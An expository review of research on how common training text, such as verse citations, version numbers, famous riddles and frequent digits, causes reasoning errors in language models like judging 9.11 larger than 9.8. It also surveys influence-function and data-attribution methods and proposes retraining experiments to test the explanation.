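*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of overriding. It examines Tülu 3, a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 whose developers published their post-training data. About 250 of the training examples correct a false premise. For example, when asked when James Watt invented the airplane, the model should reply that he didn't. The replies in these examples are all true, but the finished chatbot also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked a question in the same form.

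Murray and colleagues then retrained the model with different numbers of these examples and found that it denied fewer true facts when there were fewer examples. Adding examples in the same format that accepted true facts also reduced the error. In every version, the model still rejected over 90% of false claims. The most important similarity to the genre explanation is that every sentence in the data was accurate, and the model erred by giving a format's usual answer to a question that only resembled that format.

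They also found cases where format affected reasoning. Some of Tülu 3's training tasks involve extracting data, with headings such as "Context:" and one-word answers. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into that style, Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens on average, often skipping its working, and its performance dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not had the same training, barely changed. The missing working probably caused the drop, which makes this a different kind of interference from misreading a number.

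Another result complicates Stevens's finding that dollar signs help models subtract. Murray and colleagues added TeX to ordinary maths questions, and Tülu 3 did worse. In its training data, TeX often appeared with solutions that call a Python library, so the chatbot wrote similar code and, unable to run it, made up the output. A mathematical cue evidently leads a model to reproduce whatever accompanied it in training, whether or not that helps.

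Researchers have also planted shortcuts in harder tests that involve reasoning. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), a model trained to reason in internal activity instead of words was then trained on multiple-choice questions in which C was correct 75% of the time. Afterwards, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, up from roughly 30%. In *CausalFlip* (2026), Wang, Zhu and Li paired each test question about cause and effect with a nearly identical training question that had the opposite answer. Models trained only on the answers did poorly, while models also trained on the reasoning steps did better, though adding irrelevant text before the steps made them less accurate. The planted cue was the position of the answer in the first experiment and the wording of the question in the second, so neither tested a string with two legitimate readings.

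### How far is this from 9.11?

Most of these experiments plant the correlation during fine-tuning, just before the test. The effect of text seen early in pretraining has much longer to fade. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), researchers inserted one 194-token passage at step 200 of a 9,536-step run and compared the result with otherwise identical runs. The passage's effect was measurable at first but had decayed by the end of the run. However, a model sees a genre many times during pretraining, and repetition matters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put the answers to test questions into pretraining data. Four repetitions raised the model's scores by about one percentage point, and 144 raised them by 19.

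Their study also suggests that the missing experiment is practical. They ran ten experiments inside a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, altering only 1.8% of the data, with little effect on the model's overall performance. In one of them, replacing 0.09% of the data with maths problems significantly improved the model's reasoning on such problems.

A similar run could plant the 9.11 error itself. Researchers would invent several separators, so that 9¦8 and 9¦11 might be quantities in some documents and shelf labels in others. Each separator would appear in the same amount of quantity text but a different amount of label text. Researchers would then test whether the model picks the larger of two quantities when given no other context. If common genres cause the error, separators with more label text should produce more errors. If the model is applying a rule from whole numbers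 instead, the error rate should be about the same across separators.

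## Which other reasoning errors follow what is common in training text?

If common text can make a model misread 9.11, it should also cause similar errors in tasks unrelated to verses or version numbers. Researchers have linked several other mistakes to what is common or rare in training text. Some come from scarcity, where the model has seen too little of something to learn it well. Others come from interference, where the model gives an answer that belongs to something more common. Among GPT-4's cipher mistakes, its trouble with the rare shift of two looks like scarcity, while writing "own" for "owl" is interference.

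The genre explanation requires interference from common text. A model's wrong answers can help distinguish this from a scarcity of training examples for the skill. Scarcity should produce varied errors, while interference should repeatedly produce the answer that would be right for the common text. The interference should also worsen as the model learns that text better. Both causes can occur together, because a skill the model has barely learned is easier to override.

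### Rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, 2022) counted how often whole numbers appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus, and tested models trained on it. They asked the largest, GPT-J-6B, to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. They compared its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the most frequent 10% with its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the least frequent 10%.

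With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 88% of the additions right, and its accuracy was 17 percentage points higher on the most frequent numbers than on the rarest. For multiplication, it got 36% right and the gap was 78 points, so it must have scored at least 78% on the most frequent numbers and at most 22% on the rarest. With 16 examples, its accuracy on multiplication rose to 41%, but the gap was still 73 points. There was almost no gap when the model converted decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, once the prompt contained eight examples.

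The effect of frequency is probably smaller than these gaps suggest. Each group contains only about ten numbers, and the frequent ones are likely to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer because they are nearly the same size. The model did more than 20 points better with 24, the more frequent number, although 24 also has more convenient factors.

Razeghi and colleagues linked accuracy directly to counts from the models' own training corpus, but their results show only that models do worse with rarer numbers. These numbers were only relatively rare, since they appeared millions of times. The study measured how often answers were wrong, not whether the wrong answers were the answers to more common sums.

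A later study, *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers. It tested 13 text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. For example, a model should place the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" closer to an answer with a 20% stake than to one with a 5% stake. The models placed the correct answer closer 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

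This is weak evidence against Razeghi and colleagues' result. The models did barely better than chance, which leaves little room for a difference between frequent and rare numbers. Deng and colleagues also inferred each number's frequency from the size of its internal representation, which tends to be smaller for common tokens, rather than counting occurrences in a corpus. And the task involves no calculation, so frequency could affect multiplication even if it has no effect on this task.

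### Rare digits and swapped separators

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, rewrote 336 sums from the digits used in English into 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, and changed nothing else. They also sampled four public corpora to see how common each script was. The digits used in English made up 72% of the digits they found, Perso-Arabic digits 12% and Devanagari digits 9%. No other script exceeded 1.4%.

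The large models could usually read the unfamiliar digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted numbers into ordinary digits with an average accuracy of 92%, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 89%, and Llama 3.3 70B with 77%. But their accuracy on the sums fell by roughly 66–87% on average. Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference, but listing which digit was which helped more than any other change to the prompt.

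The models could read the digits and do arithmetic, so they probably made these errors because they had seen few sums written in these scripts. The statistical penalty was smallest for Perso-Arabic and Devanagari, the two most common alternatives. It was largest for Chinese, but the Chinese numbers were written out with characters for "hundred" and "ten thousand", which makes them harder for reasons other than rarity.

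The researchers also kept the ordinary digits and changed the separators. The last column below converts their statistical estimates into odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, with the usual English format set to 1:

| Format | Share of formatted numbers in the corpora | Relative odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 1 |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 |
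| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | 0.26 |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 0.10 |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 |

The models did worst when the comma and the full stop swapped roles, as they do in much of Europe, even though that format is three times as common as the rarest one, which uses an apostrophe. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this is because groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in text that has nothing to do with arithmetic. Many of these strings in the corpora are IP addresses, the numerical labels of computers on a network.

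There may be a simpler reason. In this format, 4.359 means 4359, but an English reader would take it as slightly more than four. No other format writes whole numbers in a way that has such a common second reading. If this is the reason, the error closely parallels the one with 9.11, except that here the decimal reading is the mistaken one.

The wrong answers could show which explanation is right. The sum of 922.436,38 and 4.359 is 926.795,38, but a model that reads only the second number in the English way would get 922,440.739. Reddy and colleagues sorted the errors into broad types, such as arithmetic and formatting mistakes, but didn't report how many matched the English reading. Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20–60%, so the models could often do the sums once the context showed how to read the numbers. Interference is therefore likely but not proven.

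### Too many ones

In many collections of real figures, such as populations and prices, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit *d*:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Benford's law predicts that about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that digit frequencies in Olmo-mix-1124, the 22.4-terabyte corpus behind the OLMo 2 models, closely follow this pattern. They then tested whether models write too many small digits.

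They wrote more than 1,000 questions for each of seven tasks: addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest whole number, solving a linear equation, and continuing a sequence. They balanced the questions so that each digit from 0 to 9 made up a tenth of the digits in the correct answers. All six models they tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare.

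The bias was stronger in the models' errors. The first incorrect digits in Mistral-7B's wrong answers closely followed Benford's law. Two of the errors included an extra 1 that the arithmetic doesn't explain. When solving 366*k* + 9029 = 14885, one model correctly reached 5856 ÷ 366, which is 16, but then wrote 161. Another mistake was copying 14100 from the question as 14110.

However, a model could produce this pattern of wrong digits without preferring small ones. If it correctly multiplied the wrong numbers, many of its answers would still begin with 1, because products tend to follow Benford's law. The copying errors are better evidence of a preference because copying involves no calculation.

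Shao and colleagues traced the preference for small digits to feed-forward neurons in the last layers. To score a neuron, they converted its output into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary and looked at where the ten digits came:

score for digit *d* = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) / (rank of *d*)

If a neuron strongly promotes the digit 1, then 1 ranks near the top for that neuron and gets a high score. Each digit's total score across the neurons had a correlation of 0.95 with its frequency in the corpus, although this is based on only ten digits.

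They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that favoured 1 most strongly, and only while the model was writing digits. The effects on accuracy were largest for Qwen2.5-7B. The damage in this table is the difference between the share of answers repaired and the net change in accuracy:

| Task | Share of 1s in answers | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
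| Evaluating a function | 16.5% → 14.9% | 3.5% | 2.3% | +1.2 points |
| Linear equation | 15.9% → 14.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% | +0.7 points |
| Nearest whole root | 16.3% → 13.5% | 5.0% | 5.8% | −0.8 points |
| Next in sequence | 14.1% → 12.4% | 4.7% | 3.4% | +1.3 points |

The intervention spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. Another table in the paper gives different accuracies for the same intervention, including a small loss on linear equations instead of a gain. Almost any disturbance will correct some answers and spoil others, so the corrections could be coincidental, though the researchers argue that this is unlikely. Transluce compared its Bible-verse neurons with randomly chosen ones, but this paper includes no such comparison.

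The most revealing results are Mistral-7B's on roots, where switching off the neurons cut the share of 1s from 21.6% to 10.7%, close to the correct 10%, but accuracy stayed below 1%. The model could not find the roots, and its preference for 1 had mostly affected which wrong answer it gave. The genre explanation of the 9.11 error, however, requires a bias that makes a model fail questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

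The bias towards small digits is probably a mild form of interference, but the evidence linking it to the corpus is incomplete. The researchers examined the corpus of only one model in the study, OLMo 2, and they could not analyse that model's first wrong digits because it reads several digits as one token. They also do not claim that the corpus caused the bias, since showing this would require changing the training data.

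### Phrases that trigger wrong answers

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a general account of how common text leads to false statements. They look at subsequences, which are sets of tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence *s* in the prompt and a subsequence *o* in the answer is

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [ P(*o* in answer, given *s* in prompt) / P(*o* in answer) ]

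If a singer's name appears in 1% of all answers but in 20% of answers to prompts that mention a certain film, the association is log 20, or about 3.

If subsequences act independently, their associations with an answer add up. When a right and a wrong answer are equally common overall, the model gives the wrong one a higher probability if its associations have the larger total. Independence is a strong assumption, but the formula separates scarcity from interference. Under scarcity, both totals are close to zero because the model has learned too little, and its answer is largely a guess. Under interference, the wrong answer has a much larger total than the right one, and the model makes a confident mistake.

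Training favours common subsequences. In a simplified model, Sun and colleagues show that the push to correct an association is at most proportional to

(frequency of the subsequence) × (gap between the model's prediction and the training data)

A badly wrong prediction about a rare subsequence may therefore produce a smaller correction than a slightly wrong one about a common subsequence.

In one example, researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper and gave only its address on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. GPT-4o described a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which is famous among AI researchers. To find the cause, they randomly replaced parts of the prompt and searched for the tokens that most reliably reproduced the wrong answer. Fragments of the address were enough to make GPT-4o name the Adam paper, even when the rest of the prompt was about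 a cat jumping over the moon.

The address's resemblance to others had led GPT-4o to a famous paper, much as 9.11 may lead a model to apply the rules for verses. But GPT-4o could not open the address in this test, so unless it had memorised the address, it had no correct answer to override. The famous paper took the place of a missing answer, as the surname rule did in Wang and colleagues' invented biographies.

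The researchers had better evidence about the corpus for Olmo-7B because its training data is public. For each trigger they found, they calculated the share of documents containing it that also contained the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. This is the most direct link between a corpus and particular wrong answers in any of these studies, though it is still a correlation. The tests also mostly required the model to recall information, such as citations, biographies and software package names, rather than reason.

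### Famous puzzles without the trick

Altered puzzles show this interference most clearly. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

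Nine models, running without extended reasoning, answered each original and altered riddle ten times. They got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered riddles. The 100 people in the study did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% on the originals to 34.6% on the altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it still had a trick.

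To measure how well the models remembered the originals, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked for the rest. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. The scarcity of altered versions in the training text can't easily explain this, because none of them was likely to be there, however famous the original was. But a model with good recall can still avoid the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini rarely fell for the altered ones.

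Some of the altered riddles are odd questions, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", so it is reasonable to suspect a trick. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous logic puzzles trivially easy. To help control for this problem, they rewrote 64 of the easy versions with a new setting but the same logic. In one original puzzle, whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver must work out whether all of them can end up the same colour. With 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, they can't. In the easy version, there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon. The rewritten version replaced the chameleons with football fans who change teams.

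These are the accuracies of five of the models on those 64 puzzles:

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better when the easy puzzles no longer resembled the famous ones. They could therefore often follow the logic, but the resemblance interfered. The gain for o3 was only about three puzzles, and the new versions may have been clearer because two language models wrote the first drafts. But the wrong answers also point to interference. On the full set of 97 easy puzzles, 22 of o1's wrong answers and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's almost exactly repeated the solution to the original puzzle. Both are reasoning models, so working through a problem before answering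 did not remove the effect.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) named the same failure after testing eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors. Several models still recommended switching in the altered version, where it is the wrong choice. This is interference, because the models gave the correct answer to the original puzzle. The same study also disguised classic probability problems without changing their answers, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. That drop shows only that familiar wording had helped the models.

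It is less clear that a genre causes the interference. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the format of a riddle is enough to set off the search for a trick, but every altered question closely resembled one particular riddle. The models may have been recalling that riddle rather than reacting to riddles in general. Testing them on plain questions written in the style of a riddle, but unlike any existing one, would distinguish between these explanations. The 9.11 error seems more general, since Llama also made mistakes on ordinary pairs such as 14.6 and 14.12.

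The puzzle studies also don't count how often the original puzzles occur in training text. A model's recall of a riddle is a reasonable substitute for that count, but recall also depends on the model's size and on how memorable the riddle is. If a model's training corpus is public, researchers could count the copies of each puzzle and check whether the most common ones cause the most errors when altered.

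## Can the error be traced to particular training documents?

Counting how often a string or a puzzle occurs can show that errors are associated with common text, but it can't identify the documents behind a particular error. Data attribution tries to identify them by estimating how much each training document contributes to a model's behaviour. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare its answers. Repeating this for hundreds of millions of documents is infeasible, so researchers use a formula, the influence function, to estimate the result without retraining. The estimates are fairly good for some grammatical patterns and worse for facts. No published study appears to have applied them to the 9.11 error.

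### How an influence function works

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers written together as *θ*, to make the average loss *J* over *N* documents as small as possible. Suppose one document gets a little extra weight, *ε*. The quantity to minimise becomes

*J*(*θ*) + *ε* *L*(document)

where *L*(document) is the model's loss on that document. At the lowest point every slope is zero. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, so

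∇*J* + *ε* ∇*L*(document) = 0

Without the extra weight, ∇*J* was zero by itself. Now the parameters have to shift until ∇*J* cancels the new term. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of how fast each slope changes with each parameter, so a small shift Δ*θ* changes ∇*J* by *H*Δ*θ*. Solving for the shift gives

Δ*θ* = −*ε* *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(document)

where *H*⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, undoes multiplication by *H*. The effect on a query (the question and answer under study) is this shift multiplied by the gradient of the query's loss. Removing a document is the same as setting *ε* to −1/*N*, so

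change in *L*(query) ≈ (1/*N*) ∇*L*(query)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(document)

If the result is positive, the model would predict the answer less well without the document, so the document helped to produce that answer.

A model with a single parameter is a simpler case. If the slopes are −2 for the query and −3 for the document, the curvature is 4, and there are 1,000 documents, removing the document raises the query's loss by (−2 × −3) / (4 × 1,000), or 0.0015. The loss rises because both slopes have the same sign, so learning the document also improves the answer. If the curvature were 40, the effect would be a tenth as large, because the other documents would keep the parameter closer to its original value.

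For the 9.11 error, the best query is probably the gap in log probability between the two answers, log *p*("8") − log *p*("11"), at the token where they first differ. If removing a document would widen this gap, the document had been pushing the model towards 9.11. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a smoothed version of such a gap to study grammar, rather than accuracy, because a small change in the parameters usually doesn't change whether an answer is right.

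### What EK-FAC and TrackStar simplify

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. The document gradients also require a lot of computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking a whole corpus for one query takes about as much as pretraining.

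Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC, which simplifies the Hessian by treating each layer separately, ignoring how a change in one layer affects the slopes in another. Within a layer, it replaces the full table with two much smaller ones, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, the size in Llama 3.1 8B, the two tables have about 222 million entries in total, compared with about 3.4 quadrillion in the full one. EK-FAC then re-estimates how sharply the loss curves in each of the directions derived from the two tables. They also left out the attention layers.

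TrackStar, introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), also simplifies the gradients. It divides each slope by its typical size, compresses the list of slopes to 65,536 numbers by random projection, reduces the weight of directions that many examples share, and scales the result to length one. The score is the similarity between the document's list and the query's. Because researchers can store the documents' lists and reuse them for new queries, Chang and colleagues could search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's corpus.

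TrackStar estimates the shared directions partly from the queries, so that wording common to all of them doesn't dominate the ranking. If the queries are all about dotted pairs, they also share the dotted format, and TrackStar might then lower the ranking of the verses and release notes that researchers are looking for.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods with real retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets, and checked how well each method predicted the changes for 50 test passages:

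| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few segments of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is by far the most accurate method, but researchers can use it only on training runs they carry out themselves, which rules out the pretraining of most existing models. The methods that scale to pretraining had correlations of 0.26 and 0.18, so their scores for individual documents are not very reliable. Averages over thousands of documents may still be informative.

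The formula also assumes that training has reached a lowest point, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Even a perfect calculation would therefore estimate how the finished model responds to a small change in a document's weight, which is not quite the same as the effect of retraining without that document.

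Following the whole training run avoids these assumptions but introduces other errors. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that such methods often assume a simpler training procedure than the one developers use. Correcting this raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 in one GPT-2 test. The estimates were also less accurate for examples seen long before the end of training, which is a problem for tracing features that may form early in pretraining.

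### Documents that show how, and documents that give the answer

Ruis and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind on reasoning, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. The reasoning queries covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and linear equations.

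The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did contain documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents ranked lower.

The documents that influenced reasoning tended to show a method. For the slope questions, text or code explaining how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 queries with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others in a similar way, even though the numbers differed. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, so the resemblance between the questions doesn't explain it. The format of the worked steps did account for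 some of it.

If the 9.11 error works in the same way, researchers should search the corpus for documents that put numbered labels in order, whatever the numbers, rather than for pages that contain both 9.8 and 9.11. These documents should influence the model's comparison of 14.6 and 14.12 in much the same way as its comparison of 9.8 and 9.11. They should also help the model answer correctly when someone asks which of two software versions is newer. If the documents that make the model more likely to pick 9.11 as the larger number have no influence on the version question, that would be evidence against the genre explanation.

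The study gives no direct evidence about the error, because the researchers chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time and whose answers were never fractions. They covered only 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text and left out the fine-tuning data. They could have missed a rare but important kind of document, though they give good reasons to doubt that this explains their results.

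### Do the rankings find the right documents?

It is easy to think of a plausible explanation for a document's high ranking after the fact. In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models on a corpus with and without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They then took the test items that only the model trained on the full corpus got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

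They compared EK-FAC's simpler relative K-FAC, TrackStar, and a method that ignores curvature altogether. These are the best shares of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the target:

| Target | Example | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity word | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Question-word order, or words that need a negative | "Which girls ran?"; "not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
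| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a mixed public corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | the same | 26% |

BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision. Verse citations and version numbers also follow patterns that are easy to search for, so it makes sense to run a keyword search alongside influence functions when studying the 9.11 error.

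The low precision for facts may not reflect a flaw in the method. When the researchers removed the supporting sentences, accuracy on facts fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models could often give the right answer without them. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. These sentences may well have influenced the answer by making "Paris" a more likely word. Chang and colleagues likewise found that many influential passages don't state the fact, and that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that do.

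Dai and colleagues tested whether such indirect evidence matters. They trained models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they identified the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it. One such sentence, about competing with "those products", seems to help a model choose "this sketch" over "this sketches". Retraining without these 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 points. This happened for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting parameters. In the five cases where they could make the comparison, removing 60,000 indirect sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon.

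Numbered contract clauses, episode lists and tables of contents might also lead a model to order numbers like Bible verses, and a filter for Bible citations would miss them.

Sindlinger and colleagues also found that removing sentences sometimes corrected an answer. The full model failed to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, but the filtered model, whose training data no longer included Warsaw as a competing answer, got it right. None of the removed sentences was false, so this is the closest result so far to what the genre explanation predicts for removing scripture. But the test was multiple-choice, and the removal made one wrong option less likely. Similarly, deleting the string "9.11" from the corpus might make a model less likely to write it without improving its ability to compare decimals.

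A technical problem could distort a search for scripture in particular. The researchers found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts had no finite verb, as in the newspaper dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. A bare line such as "Version 9.11" or "Matthew 9:11" could rank higher for the same reason, even if it had little effect.

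In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents were responsible. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that the attribution method EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced that share further.

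Part of the cause is the factor 1 − *p* in the gradient of the training penalty, which gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. On a page that quotes a famous verse and then discusses it, the less predictable discussion would count for much more than the verse. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens. For one simple method, these changes raised the share of correct documents recovered from 0.01 to 1.00. The test used invented functions with unique names, so the improvement on ordinary web text would probably be smaller.

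### Starting from a neuron instead of an answer

Transluce found that Bible-verse neurons affect Llama's answer, so researchers could try to trace the neurons instead of the answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) published a method for this in February, in *Concept Influence*. They replace the query's loss in the formula with the activation *a* of a chosen feature:

change in *a* ≈ (1/*N*) ∇*a*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(document)

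The same formula applies to a single neuron, which is a feature with only one component. If the result is negative, removing the document from the training data would lower the neuron's activation, so the document had contributed to it.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on data that was half harmless and half harmful, such as dangerous medical advice. They ranked the examples by their influence on a feature for "evil" behaviour, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. This ranking method, called Concept Influence, identified the harmful data better than ordinary influence functions did. For one question about revenge, the ordinary method identified training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence identified examples about criminality and conspiracy theories.

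They also tested a method that was 20 times as fast, which ranks documents by how strongly they activate the feature. On a real dataset of chatbot conversations, it gave the best balance of safety and ability. But it would be circular for Bible neurons, because Choi and colleagues labelled those neurons by looking at the text that activates them most. The method would return scripture almost by definition, which wouldn't show that scripture had created the neurons.

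Concept Influence avoids the circularity if researchers trace which training documents make the neurons fire on "which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" and, separately, which make them fire on a Gospel passage. If the same pages of scripture rank highest for both, that supports the genre explanation. If version lists and tables of contents rank highest for the arithmetic question, the neurons handle numbered labels in general. So far, though, the method has been used on fine-tuning data, and tracing pretraining data is a much larger problem.

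Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced internal parts of language models to pretraining data. They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. They applied the influence formula to the parameters of one such head at a time and replaced the query's loss with a test of copying. They used small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, whose data and training steps are public.

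The most influential samples were full of repetition. Many were in LaTeX or XML, which wraps data in repeated tags, and one consisted of the letters "Aczg" over and over. Removing the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, made the heads appear later, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. Duplicating the influential samples made the heads appear sooner.

These results suggest caution about the Bible neurons. The training documents that shape a component of a model may not resemble the text researchers later name it after. For example, XML was important for induction heads, which would be hard to guess from their name. Similarly, scripture could activate a neuron most strongly even if lists of software releases did more to form it.

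Another caution is that removing the documents may not prevent the error. The delayed heads eventually became about as strong as the others, and they continued to develop even when the researchers hid 95% of the samples during part of training. Copying helps to predict almost any text, so ordinary text was enough to build the heads. If putting 11 after 8 is useful in many genres, a model trained without scripture would probably learn it from other text, perhaps a little later.

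The comparison is limited because verse citations are a much narrower subject than copying, and a neuron that responds only to them might never form if the training data had none. The method also counts only a document's direct effect on the chosen part of the model. Earlier layers process 9.11 before it reaches a Bible neuron, and the documents that shaped those layers would not appear in the neuron's ranking.

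### Retraining without scripture, versions or dates

The decisive experiment would be to remove the suspected text from a corpus and train the model again. This would show whether a common genre causes the error in a model trained on ordinary data, which planting an invented separator does not show.

Llama is unsuitable because its pretraining corpus isn't public. OLMo 2's is, and its smaller models trained on 4 trillion tokens, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *Moir* (2026) gives the mixture as 95.4% web pages, with small amounts of code, scientific papers, mathematics and Wikipedia. Researchers would have to find scripture and release notes by their format. The experiment could then run as follows:

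1. Confirm that the model gets pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 wrong. Find its neurons for verses, versions and dates, and switch them off to check that they affect the answer.
2. Trace both the neurons' activations and the gap between the two answers to training documents.
3. Remove one kind of text at a time, then all of them together, and retrain from the same starting parameters with the remaining data in the same order.
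4. Retrain other models without equal amounts of random text, matched for length and word frequency.
5. Compare the models on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, and also on pairs like 9.1 and 9.12, where a model that just avoids longer numbers would do worse.

The main explanations predict different changes in the error rate, relative to the random removals:

| Text removed | If verses cause the error | If numbered labels in general cause it | If a whole-number rule causes it |
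|---|---|---|---|
| Verse citations | large fall | small fall or none | no change |
| Version numbers | no change | small fall or none | no change |
| Verses, versions, dates and section numbers | large fall | large fall | no change |

Researchers need to test removing the genres together because, if several support the same rule, removing any one of them may have no effect. Testing them only one at a time could then lead researchers to conclude wrongly that none of them contributes to the error. Influence functions can lead to the same mistake because they estimate the effect of one document while all the others stay in place.

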